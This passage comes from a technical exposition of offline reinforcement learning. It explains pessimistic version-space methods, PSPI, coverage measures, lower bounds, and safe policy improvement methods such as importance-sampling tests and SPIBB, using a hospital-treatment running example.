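where $f(s',\pi)$ is the average of $f$ over the actions that $\pi$ takes in $s'$. The true value function $Q^\pi$ equals its own backup. For any other function, the difference $f-\mathcal T^\pi f$ is the *Bellman error*. The method works as follows:

1. For each policy $\pi$, estimate the mean squared Bellman error of every $f$ in the class from the records.
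2. Discard the functions whose estimated error exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. The rest form the *version space* of $\pi$.
3. Let $L(\pi)$ be the lowest value that any remaining function gives to $\pi$ in the starting state.
4. Choose the policy with the highest $L(\pi)$.

If the version space contains $Q^\pi$, $L(\pi)$ cannot exceed the true return. $L(\pi)$ can still be much higher than a pointwise bound, because a single function has to fit all the records at once.

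Estimating the Bellman error requires care because each record shows only one of the possible next states. Suppose a treatment leads with equal probability to recovery, which gives a reward of 1 the next day, or to relapse, which gives 0. Ignoring discounting, the treatment is worth 0.5. The recorded targets are 1 and 0, so even the true value has an average squared difference of 0.25 from them. Simply minimising squared differences over both days would assign 0.75 to recovery and 0.25 to relapse, instead of their true values of 1 and 0, because this lowers the total to 0.125 per patient.

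Xie and colleagues therefore subtract the smallest squared difference that any function in the class achieves on the same targets:

$$\mathcal E(f,\pi)=\mathcal L(f,f)-\min_{f'\in\mathcal F}\mathcal L(f',f),$$

where $\mathcal L(f',f)$ is the average of $(f'(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi))^2$ over the records. If the class contains the best fits, the corrected total is 0 for the true values and 0.0625 per patient for the wrong ones.

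### What the function class must contain

The class is *realisable* for $\pi$ if it contains $Q^\pi$. It is *Bellman complete* for $\pi$ if it also contains the backup $\mathcal T^\pi f$ of every function $f$ in the class.

Jiang and Xie show that the method needs realisability for every candidate policy but completeness only for the comparator. Since $Q^\pi$ is its own backup, no function in the class fits its targets better, apart from noise, so it stays in the version space. This is enough to make the bound valid. If completeness fails, the class may have no good fit for the targets of some wrong function. The correction then subtracts too much, and the wrong function can stay in the version space too. Extra functions can only lower a policy's bound, and the guarantee needs a tight bound only for the comparator.

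A small example shows how badly the method can do without completeness. Suppose there is one policy and two equally common states. The first state leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero. The candidate functions have the value $\theta$ in the first state and $2\theta$ in the second, where $\theta$ may be positive or negative. The class contains the true value function, $\theta=0$. For any $\theta$, the targets are $2\gamma\theta$ in both states, and the best fit in the class has the coefficient $1.2\gamma\theta$. At $\gamma=5/6$ this equals $\theta$, so every function has a corrected error of zero and even unlimited data would not rule out any of them.

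Fitted Q iteration also fails here, because at $\gamma=0.9$ each round multiplies $\theta$ by 1.08 and the estimates grow without limit. Jiang and Xie credit Tsitsiklis and Van Roy with proving in 1996 that fitted methods can diverge even with unlimited data and a one-feature class that contains the true value function.

Enlarging the class makes realisability easier to satisfy but can break completeness. A class that contains only $Q^\pi$ is complete for $\pi$. After adding one wrong function, the analyst must also add its backup, the backup of that backup, and so on, to keep the class complete.

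PEVI needs a stronger assumption because subtracting a penalty from a value estimate can produce a function outside the function class. The class must therefore contain the Bellman backups of arbitrary functions. According to Jiang and Xie, a linear class has this property only if the environment is linear in the sense that PEVI's guarantee assumes.

### How the guarantee follows

Let $J_f(\pi)$ be the value that $f$ gives to $\pi$ at the start. For any function,

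$$J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\big[f-\mathcal T^\pi f\big],$$

so the error in the return is the average Bellman error along the policy's own path, multiplied by the rough horizon. Every function in the comparator's version space has a small squared Bellman error on the data. Moving from the data to the comparator's path multiplies this squared error by at most the concentrability coefficient $C$. With the central inequality, this gives

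$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return, $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\Pi|$ are the numbers of functions and policies, $1-\delta$ is the confidence level, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant.

As with PEVI, the constants in the proof are too large for practical use. Xie and colleagues set the threshold at $139V_{\max}^2\ln(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)/n$ for a realisable class. With a million functions, a million policies, 95% confidence and a million transitions from the ward, where $V_{\max}=10$, the threshold is about 0.43. Functions within this threshold may have a typical Bellman error of about 0.65 per step, which could shift the estimated return by 6.5 out of 10.

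The guarantee also degrades gradually when the data miss part of the comparator's path. Suppose the comparator spends 95% of its time on pairs with a coverage ratio of about 4 and the other 5% on pairs with a ratio of 400. Using 400 for the whole path makes the bound ten times larger than using 4. Xie and colleagues prove that the bound can use 4 instead, plus a term for the remaining 5% that depends on how much the highest and lowest surviving functions differ there. If the difference contributes 1 per visit, the extra term is $0.05\times1/(1-0.9)=0.5$. The analyst doesn't have to choose where to divide the path, because the guarantee holds for every division.

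### The practical loop

The policy with the highest bound is hard to find. In the kidney example, switching only one type of patient to the new treatment lowers the bound from 0.40 to 0.33, while switching both raises it to 0.56. A search that changes one state at a time would therefore stop at the standard treatment. Checking every policy isn't feasible either for a ward with many states, because there are too many policies.

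Xie and colleagues propose *Pessimistic Soft Policy Iteration* (PSPI), which alternates between evaluating a policy and adjusting it:

1. Start with a policy $\pi_1$ that chooses all actions with equal probability.
2. Find the function $f_k$ that minimises $f(s_0,\pi_k)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(f,\pi_k)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The first term favours a low return and the second a good fit to the data.
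3. In every state, multiply the probability of each action by $\exp(\eta f_k(s,a))$ and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. This is a *softmax* update, and $\eta$ sets its size.
4. After $K$ rounds of steps 2 and 3, return an equal mixture of $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$. For each new patient, the hospital draws one of these policies at random and follows it for the whole stay.

The table shows the loop running on the kidney example, with $\eta=1$ and a fixed range for $\theta$ in place of the $\lambda$ term. At the start, every $\theta$ gives the same return, so we take $\theta=0.5$.

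| After round | Worst θ in that round | New treatment, good kidney function | New treatment, poor kidney function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 61% | 47% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 58% | 58% |
| 20 | −0.5 | 96% | 96% |

In the first round, the update favours the new treatment for patients with good kidney function. This makes −0.5 the worst value of $\theta$, so the next round's update favours the new treatment for the other patients. Over each pair of rounds, the policy shifts towards the new treatment for both types of patient.

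Jiang and Xie's analysis divides the loss in each round into three parts. The first is how much higher $f_k$ is for the comparator's actions than for those of $\pi_k$. Because the policy is updated gradually, the average of this part over the rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$. The second is the Bellman error of $f_k$ along the comparator's path, which is small if the data cover that path. The third is how much $f_k$ overestimates the value of $\pi_k$, which pessimistic evaluation keeps at or below zero. The second part uses the backup for $\pi_k$ rather than the comparator's, so PSPI needs completeness for every policy the loop might produce.

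PSPI is faster to compute than the full search but has a weaker guarantee. The bound on the loss shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ for the full search, compared with $n^{-1/5}$ for PSPI in general and $n^{-1/3}$ for PSPI with linear functions. Halving the bound therefore takes 4 times as much data for the full search, 32 times for PSPI in general and 8 times for linear PSPI. Xie and colleagues consider part of the general analysis conservative, so the actual loss may fall faster.

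With linear functions, step 2 is a convex quadratic problem that standard solvers can handle. With neural networks, the correction term turns step 2 into a minimisation with a maximisation inside, which is hard to train, so the neural version, ATAC, uses an approximation.

The same kind of loop works if the records contain only a final outcome, such as one score for a patient's entire stay. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, fit daily rewards that add up to the recorded scores while they evaluate the policy pessimistically. For a task with $H$ steps, their method needs about $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ patients to limit the loss to $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithms. Their bound on the loss is $H$ times the bound with daily rewards. They also prove that some problems need on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ patients even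 with good coverage, so no method can avoid needing the extra patients in general.

### Finer measures of coverage

The concentrability coefficient compares the data with the comparator's path pair by pair. This is stricter than necessary, because the proof only has to transfer the Bellman errors of functions in the class. Jiang and Xie describe two finer measures:

$$C^{\mathrm{sq}}_\pi=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2]}{\mathbb E_{d^D}[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2]},\qquad C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{(\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[f-\mathcal T^\pi f])^2}{\mathbb E_{d^D}[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2]}.$$

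In $C^{\mathrm{avg}}$, positive and negative errors along the policy's path can cancel before squaring. For a complete linear class with features $\phi$, $C^{\mathrm{avg}}$ is at most $\bar\phi^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}\bar\phi$, where $\bar\phi$ is the average feature vector along the policy's path and $\Sigma_D$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data distribution.

The kidney example fits this form. The new treatment has features (0.8, 0.6) for good kidney function and (0.8, −0.6) for poor kidney function, and the coefficients are 0.7 and $\theta$. Suppose that all the records come from other treatments, and that 99% of them have features (1, 0) and 1% have (0, 1). Then $\Sigma_D$ has 0.99 and 0.01 on its diagonal. The comparator gives everyone the new treatment, so its average feature vector is (0.8, 0).

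| Coverage measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrability coefficient | new treatment never recorded | infinite |
| Pointwise measure (PEVI) | 0.64/0.99 + 0.36/0.01 | 36.6 |
| Bound on $C^{\mathrm{sq}}$ | larger of 0.64/0.99 and 0.36/0.01 | 36.0 |
| Bound on $C^{\mathrm{avg}}$ | 0.64/0.99 | 0.65 |

The whole-policy method needs data only in the direction of the average, while PEVI needs data in every feature direction that the comparator visits, including the second direction, which has few records. PEVI would need about 57 times as many records to bring its coverage term down to the same size as the whole-policy method's.

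The advantage disappears if errors cannot cancel. If all patients had good kidney function, the average would be (0.8, 0.6) and the bound on $C^{\mathrm{avg}}$ would also be 36.6. A small $C^{\mathrm{avg}}$ also doesn't ensure accurate estimates for each type of patient. Jiang and Xie note that accurate values at particular states require stricter coverage, as in $C^{\mathrm{sq}}$.

An analyst usually can't calculate the concentrability coefficient, because it depends on where the comparator would go, but can check from the records whether every feature direction has some data. Xie and colleagues prove that if every direction does, and the linear class is realisable and complete, then learning with that class is reliable as the data grow. In the example, the smallest diagonal entry is 0.01, so both finer measures are at most 100 for any policy whose feature vectors have length 1 or less.

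### The shape of the plausible set

Xie and colleagues' own theorem for linear classes contains the average length of the rescaled feature vectors, as in the pointwise measure. For tasks with one decision, Li and colleagues, in their paper on $\ell_p$ confidence sets, prove a tighter guarantee for the same method that contains the length of the *average* vector. They also show that the shape of the set of plausible coefficients affects the guarantee. Let $\hat\theta$ be the least-squares estimate from $n$ records with $d$ features. Their sets are

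$$\Theta_p=\Big\{\theta:\big\|\Sigma_D^{1/2}(\theta-\hat\theta)\big\|_p\le\beta/2\Big\},\qquad \beta=d^{1/p}\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(d/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\Sigma_D$ is now the average over the records. The $p$-norm $\|x\|_p$ is the sum of the absolute entries for $p=1$, the ordinary length for $p=2$ and the largest absolute entry for $p=\infty$. After rescaling by $\Sigma_D^{1/2}$, the set is a diamond for $p=1$, a ball for $p=2$ and a box for $p=\infty$. The ball gives Bellman-consistent pessimism.

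With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss compared with the best policy is at most $\beta\|v\|_q$, where $v=\Sigma_D^{-1/2}\bar\phi$ for the best policy and $1/p+1/q=1$. For 100 features, the table gives $d^{1/p}\|v\|_q$, the part of the bound that depends on the shape.

| Rescaled average feature vector $v$ | Diamond | Ball | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry of 1, the rest 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
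| All entries 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose each of 100 rescaled coefficients may be off by about $1/\sqrt n$. A ball that allows all 100 errors at once needs a radius of about $10/\sqrt n$, so it also includes cases where a single coefficient is off by $10/\sqrt n$, which the box excludes. Apart from logarithmic factors, the box's guarantee is never worse than the others' guarantees. Li and colleagues also prove that only the box is close to the best possible on every class of problems in the family they study.

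A whole-policy bound does not always improve on separate penalties. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the box allows the worst value for every pair at once, and the method reduces to count-based penalties. With a box, any improvement over separate penalties comes from unknown quantities that affect several pairs.

### Plausible environments and robust decision processes

Value functions are not the only way to describe what the data leave open. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, start from a class of models, each of which gives the probabilities of the next state for every state and action. The method keeps every model that predicts the recorded next states almost as well as the best-fitting one. The bound for a policy is its lowest return in any of the remaining models:

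$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \min_{M\in\mathcal M_D}J_M(\pi),$$

where $\mathcal M_D$ is the set of remaining models and $J_M(\pi)$ is the return of $\pi$ in model $M$. This extends the min-max approach for deterministic environments to random ones, where a model only has to make the records reasonably likely.

For example, suppose 60 of 100 patients recovered after a treatment, and the hospital keeps every model whose log-likelihood is within 3 of the highest. The recovery probabilities in those models range from about 0.48 to 0.71. If 6 of 10 patients had recovered instead, the range would be about 0.24 to 0.90.

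The guarantee has the same form as for version spaces, because a model with accurate next-state probabilities produces value functions with small Bellman errors. It does not contain $\ln|\Pi|$, since the method fits the models without reference to any policy. The analyst no longer has to assume completeness for value functions, but the model class must contain a model that predicts every part of the next state, even parts that don't affect the reward.

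Maximising the worst return over a set of environments means solving a *robust Markov decision process*, a problem researchers studied before applying it to recorded data. In the robust problem, the user supplies the set and the difficulty is computational. A batch method must also construct the set from records and show that the resulting policy is good when the data cover the comparator. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) describes both model-based and model-free cautious methods as robust problems that differ in the set they use and in how strictly they guard against its worst member.

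Classical algorithms for robust problems assume that the environment can be at its worst for each state-action pair independently, which lets them work backwards one step at a time, much like PEVI. But this assumption would let $\theta$ take different values for the two types of patient, so it brings back the unnecessary caution. PSPI does not fully solve this problem either. Jiang and Xie find that a direct adaptation to robust problems has a guarantee only if the rewards are uncertain and the transitions are fixed. When the transitions are uncertain, the comparator visits different states in each round's worst model, and the argument for the softmax updates no longer holds.

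A set of plausible models can also be used to minimise the largest possible *regret*, the loss compared with the best policy in the true environment. Suppose a standard treatment has a mean reward of 0.40 and a new one has a mean somewhere between 0.30 and 0.90. The standard treatment has the higher worst-case return, but its regret could be as high as 0.50, while the new treatment's could be at most 0.10. A hospital that wants to minimise its largest possible regret would therefore choose the new treatment.

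### What no method can do

In ordinary regression, a class that contains the right function is enough to learn it from a reasonable amount of data. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this fails for recorded decisions, even with the usual kind of coverage. As Jiang and Xie explain, a bounded concentrability coefficient for $\pi$ and a class that contains $Q^\pi$ are not enough to estimate even that one policy's return from a reasonable amount of data. The difficulty in the two-state example therefore isn't specific to one algorithm. Foster and colleagues conclude that a method needs either much stricter coverage or a class that satisfies more than realisability. They also show that the gap between learning from records and learning by experiment can be arbitrarily large, even with a fixed number of features.

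Bellman completeness helps, but the version-space guarantee also assumes that the class contains $Q^\pi$ for every candidate policy. Many practical methods try to approximate only $Q^*$, the value function of the best policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove that a class containing $Q^*$, Bellman completeness and coverage of the best policy are not enough, even together.

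In their construction, a patient first receives treatment $u$ or $v$. One leads to a random state in group A and the other to a random state in group B, and both groups are large. All states in group A lead to one final state, and all states in group B lead to another. In the final state, the patient receives $x$, $y$ or $z$. After group B, $z$ gives a reward of 1. After group A, either $x$ or $y$ gives a reward of 1, but the records contain only $z$, so nobody can tell which. The safe plan is to go through group B and then use $z$.

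It is hard to tell from the records which first treatment leads to group B. Every state in both groups has an optimal value of 1, so $Q^*$ does not distinguish the groups. A single transition shows either which state follows $u$ or where a given state leads, but when the groups are large, the same state seldom appears in both kinds of record. The only other clue is that the treatment leading to group B has a slightly higher immediate reward, by $\Delta$.

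Liu and colleagues show that limiting the expected loss to $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of

$$\frac1\varepsilon\min\big\{\sqrt S,\;1/\Delta^2\big\}$$

transitions, where $S$ is the number of states. With $10^{12}$ states and $\Delta=0.001$, this is about a million divided by $\varepsilon$, ignoring constants. Yet the class contains only four functions, and the data cover the best policy well. Records of whole stays would link the first treatment to the final state in this simple version, but Liu and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for such records in longer tasks.

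The analysis therefore separates two sources of loss: error in estimating the value function, and the difficulty of choosing a good policy when several value functions remain plausible. Either can prevent learning on its own. The second becomes manageable if, for example, the best action is clearly better than the next best in every state, or if the objective penalises departures from a reference policy. With such a penalty, the method needs data in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^4$ in earlier work.

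Learning can also be impossible in practice when the recorded outcome is 1 only if every step succeeds. Ren and Xie prove that any method may then need on the order of $2^H$ recorded runs for a task with $H$ steps, even with deterministic transitions and good coverage at every step. For example, suppose one of two treatments is right on each of 20 days and the doctors chose at random. Only about one patient in a million would have a successful record, even though about half of the patients received the right treatment on any given day.

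## Guaranteeing improvement over the policy already in use

A hospital always has a current policy and may refuse to replace it unless the new one is almost certainly no worse. Ordinary pessimistic selection doesn't quite guarantee this. If the current policy has a return of 8 and a lower bound of 7.5, the central inequality still allows the method to choose a policy with a return of 7.6. Methods for *safe policy improvement* treat the current policy as a *baseline* and depart from it only where the data support the change.

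### Testing one candidate

A hospital can test a new policy on records that were not used to choose it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) turn this idea into a procedure in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. The hospital first sets a minimum return, usually an estimate of the baseline's return, and an acceptable probability of error $\delta$, such as 5%.

1. Put one fifth of the recorded trajectories in a search set and the rest in a test set. A *trajectory* is the complete record of one patient's stay.
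2. Use the search set to find a single candidate policy.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's return, with confidence $1-\delta$.
4. If the bound is at least the minimum return, adopt the candidate. Otherwise, report "no solution found" and keep the baseline.

Any method can do the search, even fitted Q iteration, because the guarantee comes only from the test. The split also avoids the problem of joint validity, since the test set has to support only one bound. Repeating the procedure brings the problem back, because each round has its own chance of error. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the limit on the error probability over $k$ rounds from $2\delta$ to $k\delta$, so ten rounds at $\delta = 5\%$ could have an error probability as high as 50%.

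The guarantee is relative to the minimum return the hospital enters. If it enters 7.8 and the baseline's true return is 8, the test may accept a policy worse than the baseline. A careful hospital would enter an upper bound on the baseline's return and divide $\delta$ between the two bounds, but this makes the test harder to pass.

### Importance weights

The test needs a lower bound for a policy that nobody has followed. *Importance sampling* gets one by counting each recorded trajectory more or less heavily, depending on how likely the new policy would have been to produce it. The weight of a trajectory with $H$ steps is

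$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. Suppose the doctors gave treatment A to 80% of patients and B to 20%, and the new policy always gives B. For a one-day stay, patients who received B have a weight of $1/0.2=5$ and the others have a weight of 0. The average of weight times return over all the records is then an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return.

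If the doctors never gave a treatment that the new policy uses, the records contain none of the resulting trajectories. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) show in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* that the estimate is then too low on average, as long as returns are never negative, which they ensure by rescaling all returns to lie between 0 and 1. A lower bound on the estimate's average is therefore still a lower bound on the policy's return, and policies that rely on untried treatments tend to fail the test.

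Importance sampling requires no value function, so it avoids the assumptions about realisability and completeness. It also doesn't require the recorded readings to capture everything that affects the patient's future. But it requires the probability that the doctors would choose each treatment, and this must depend only on what is in the records. Advertising software can log such probabilities, but a hospital usually has to estimate them. The environment must also stay the same, because a new strain of the infection could make the old records misleading.

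### Three ways to compute the bound

Weighted returns are difficult to bound because a few can be enormous. In a 20-step version of *mountain car*, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, Thomas and colleagues found that the largest possible weighted return was over a billion. The largest observed in 100,000 trajectories was about 316, and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the full possible range, so its 95% lower bound was −5,831,000.

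Their solution is to cut every weighted return $X_i$ off at some value $c$. This can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of the truncated values $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$ is also valid for the original ones. The bound is

$$\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\bar Y$ and $\hat V$ are the average and sample variance of the truncated values and $n$ is their number. A low cut-off discards much of the return, and a high one makes the last term large. The method chooses $c$ on one twentieth of the data and computes the bound on the rest. In mountain car, the best cut-off was about 100 and the bound rose to 0.154.

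This *concentration bound* is the only one of the three whose error probability is guaranteed for any number of trajectories. The other two use approximations that usually give higher bounds:

- **Student's t-test** treats the average weighted return as normally distributed. This becomes accurate as the number of trajectories grows, but can take a long time when a few weights are very large.
- **The bootstrap** draws many new data sets from the records, with replacement, and looks at how much their averages vary. Thomas and colleagues use 2,000 such data sets and a version that corrects for bias and skew.

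A method that relies on the t-test or the bootstrap is called *semi-safe*. In a test on artificial data with a long upper tail, the concentration bound was never too high in 100,000 trials at each sample size. The t-test's error rate started below the permitted 5% and approached it as the sample grew, while the bootstrap's stayed around 5%.

Long upper tails make the t-test cautious because an unusually large value raises both the average and the standard deviation. Rare failures make it overconfident. Suppose a policy has a return of 1 for 99% of patients and 0 for the rest. With 50 patients, there is about a 60% chance that the records contain no failures. The t-test and the bootstrap would then both give a lower bound of 1, above the true average return of 0.99. The error is small here, but a hospital worried about rare disasters should not rely on either method with so few records.

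### The cost of long stays

Each stay's weight is the product of its daily weights. Suppose the doctors chose between two treatments with equal probability on each of ten days. A deterministic policy matches a recorded stay only if all ten choices agree, which happens about once in $2^{10}=1{,}024$ stays. Each matching stay has a weight of 1,024, and the others have a weight of zero.

With 500 stays, there is about a 61% chance that none match, in which case the estimate is zero. If exactly one matches and has a return of 0.5, the estimate is 1.02, which is higher than any possible return. The estimate is correct on average over many data sets, but that is little help to a hospital with only one.

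The next table compares 95% lower bounds when the new policy always has a return of 0.5 and the number of matches is close to its expected value. It uses the best cut-off for the concentration bound and does not count the data needed to choose that cut-off.

| Recorded stays | Matching stays | Hoeffding | Concentration bound | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | −12.0 | below 0 | 0.25 |
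| 100,000 | 98 | −3.5 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 977 | −0.8 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

If the baseline had a return of 0.4, the hospital would need data from over 100,000 stays before it could use the concentration bound to justify adopting the new policy. If stays lasted 20 days, only about one in a million would match the new policy's choices every day, so even a million stays would probably not be enough for a useful bound.

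This difficulty comes from ignoring the states. Jiang and Xie point out that the problem is easy with only one state, because every record of a treatment is then informative, whatever happened before it. With 10,000 ten-day stays, there are about 50,000 records of each treatment, enough to estimate its mean daily reward to within about 0.005, but importance sampling uses only the ten stays that match in full.

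*Marginalised* importance sampling uses the states to avoid the long product. Its weights depend on how much more often the new policy would reach a given state on a given day, and on how likely it would be to choose the recorded treatment there. Yin and colleagues show that the method's expected squared error grows with a power of the number of steps instead of exponentially. However, the states must now capture everything relevant to what happens next.

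### Small changes are easier to certify

The weights also don't become too large if the new policy is close to the old one. In the ten-day stay, the new policy can remain close by following its preferred plan only with some probability each day. Smaller weights reduce the amount of data needed for a given precision, which grows roughly with the mean squared weight.

| Daily probability of the preferred treatment | Largest weight | Mean squared weight |
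|---|---|---|
| 50% (the doctors' policy) | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 58 | 9.3 |
| 100% | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Thomas and colleagues use such mixtures when the search set is small, mainly because a search over all policies tends to find a candidate that looks excellent on the search set but fails the test. They choose how far the mixture may depart from the baseline by cross-validation, repeatedly searching on part of the search set and checking the result on the rest. In mountain car, this reduced the trajectories needed to certify an improvement with the concentration bound from 900 to 400. When they repeated the procedure and collected new data with each accepted policy, they could certify an improvement with the bootstrap after as few as 50 trajectories. In all their repeated tests, wrong acceptances were absent or below 0.6%, well under the permitted 5%.

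Certifying a small improvement can still take a great deal of data. In a simulated advertising problem built from a large company's records, Thomas and colleagues compared a baseline that earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor with a new policy that earned 0.086. After 2 million trajectories, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just above the baseline. With hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, the company's website could collect this much data within weeks, but a hospital ward could not. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) likewise describes exact importance-sampling bounds as impractical in fields such as robotics, where data are scarce.

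### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

The test accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole. A policy that clearly improves the treatment of common cases may fail because it also makes poorly supported changes for rare ones. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, decide separately for each state and action. Their method, SPIBB, works as follows:

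1. Estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from the records, and choose a threshold $N_\wedge$.
2. For every state-action pair with fewer than $N_\wedge$ records, give the action the same probability as the baseline does.
3. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value.
4. Recompute the values for the new policy in the estimated environment, and repeat step 3 until the policy stops changing.

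Suppose four treatments are available in some state and the threshold is 10 records.

| Treatment | Records | Estimated value | Baseline | Standard batch method | SPIBB | SPIBB variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 | 5 | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 31 | 6 | 30% | 0% | 85% | 90% |
| C | 9 | 8 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| D | 4 | 2 | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The standard method gives everyone treatment C because of nine records. SPIBB moves patients from A to B and keeps using C and D as often as the doctors did, whereas a method with count-based penalties might drop C altogether. The variant in the last column may use a rare treatment less often than the baseline but never more often, so it drops D.

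Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss of SPIBB's policy $\hat\pi$ compared with the baseline satisfies

$$J(\pi_b)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}}-\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-\hat J(\pi_b)\big].$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute return, and $\hat J$ is the return in the estimated environment. The last bracket is the estimated improvement. If it exceeds the first term, the new policy is better than the baseline with the stated probability. The proof covers only the main version of SPIBB and assumes that the baseline produced the data. This assumption helps because the records then also include what usually happens when doctors take a well-sampled action and then carry on as before.

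The theorem requires a far larger threshold than anyone would use. One of Laroche and colleagues' test problems has 25 states, four actions and $\gamma=0.95$. With $\delta=0.05$ and a threshold of 20, the first term is about 128, and since no return exceeds 1, the guarantee is vacuous. The best policy is better than the baseline by 0.2, and certifying an estimated improvement of that size would require a threshold of about 8.2 million records per pair. Part of this is avoidable, because the factor $2^S$ allows every state to follow every other, while each move in this problem leads to at most four states. Replacing $2^{25}$ with $2^4$ reduces the threshold to about 3.5 million.

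### How SPIBB performed

The evidence for small thresholds therefore comes from experiments. In one, an agent crosses a 5 by 5 grid to reach a goal, and each move has a 75% chance of going in the intended direction. The baseline's return is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets for each setting and measured the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%.

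| Method | Average return | Worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard batch method | Above the baseline | Very poor, sometimes even with large data sets |
| High-confidence policy improvement | Above the baseline with enough data | Nearly safe |
| Robust method (highest worst-case return) | Worse than the standard method | Too low to appear on the chart |
| Rewards minus a penalty for rare actions | Among the best, if well tuned | Very poor with small data sets |
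| SPIBB | Close to the best | Safe, except with a low threshold and very little data |
| SPIBB variant | Among the best | Above the baseline |

The standard method suffered from the optimiser's curse because the baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large data set may record them only once or twice. When the data came from random actions instead, the standard method was safe with 100 trajectories. SPIBB still did better overall, although it was not completely safe with very small data sets and thresholds of 10 or less.

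The penalty method was very sensitive to the penalty weight. A weight of 0.003 worked well, but at 0.002 the method behaved like the standard one, and at 0.004 it became far too cautious. The comparison also favors the penalty and robust methods, because each is supposed to keep the baseline if its policy fails a safety test. Their policies always failed, but Laroche and colleagues used them anyway and reported the results.

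SPIBB is less useful when the baseline is poor. On randomly generated problems with 50 states, a baseline only slightly better than random was easy to beat, so the standard and penalty methods did best both on average and in the worst runs. SPIBB was too cautious with small data sets. When the baseline was close to optimal, as it would be in a hospital whose doctors already do well, only the two versions of SPIBB avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs.

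The variant usually did better than the main version despite having no guarantee, probably because the baseline tends to choose good actions, so the ones it rarely takes are often bad and dropping them helps. This doesn't hold for random data, where the main version did slightly better. Laroche and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on a simulated helicopter, where it did better than the baseline and the standard method did much worse than the baseline.

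### Using the same records less wastefully

With a fixed threshold of ten records, a treatment with nine is handled as if it had none, while any further records beyond ten make no difference. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, use the uncertainty of each estimate to limit how far the policy may move. In the example with four treatments, such a rule could give C to somewhat more than 10% of patients without giving it to everyone. Nadjahi and colleagues prove that their method is safe and report that it clearly outperforms earlier ones in experiments. It gets more improvement from the same data, but that doesn't mean a guarantee needs less data.

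SPIBB also requires the baseline policy's action probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends it to cases where these must be estimated from the records. This is closer to a hospital's situation, though the records of two patients in a rare state provide little evidence of what the doctors usually do there.

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) proposes changing the policy only at states and actions where there is high confidence of improvement, and keeping the current policy everywhere else. This produces a short list of changes that a clinician can check one by one.

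### Worst-case return and worst-case loss

The robust method did badly on the grid because it maximises the worst-case return. Its policies kept the agent in the middle, where the data are densest, instead of taking it to the goal. Staying there has a low but fairly certain return, and any route to the goal has a lower worst case if the uncertainty is large enough. But the baseline crosses the same uncertain squares to reach the goal, so following it would be no safer in those squares.

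Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, therefore compare the two policies within each plausible environment. Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of environments that the data leave open. The two objectives are

$$\max_\pi\min_{M\in\mathcal M}J_M(\pi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\pi\min_{M\in\mathcal M}\big[J_M(\pi)-J_M(\pi_b)\big].$$

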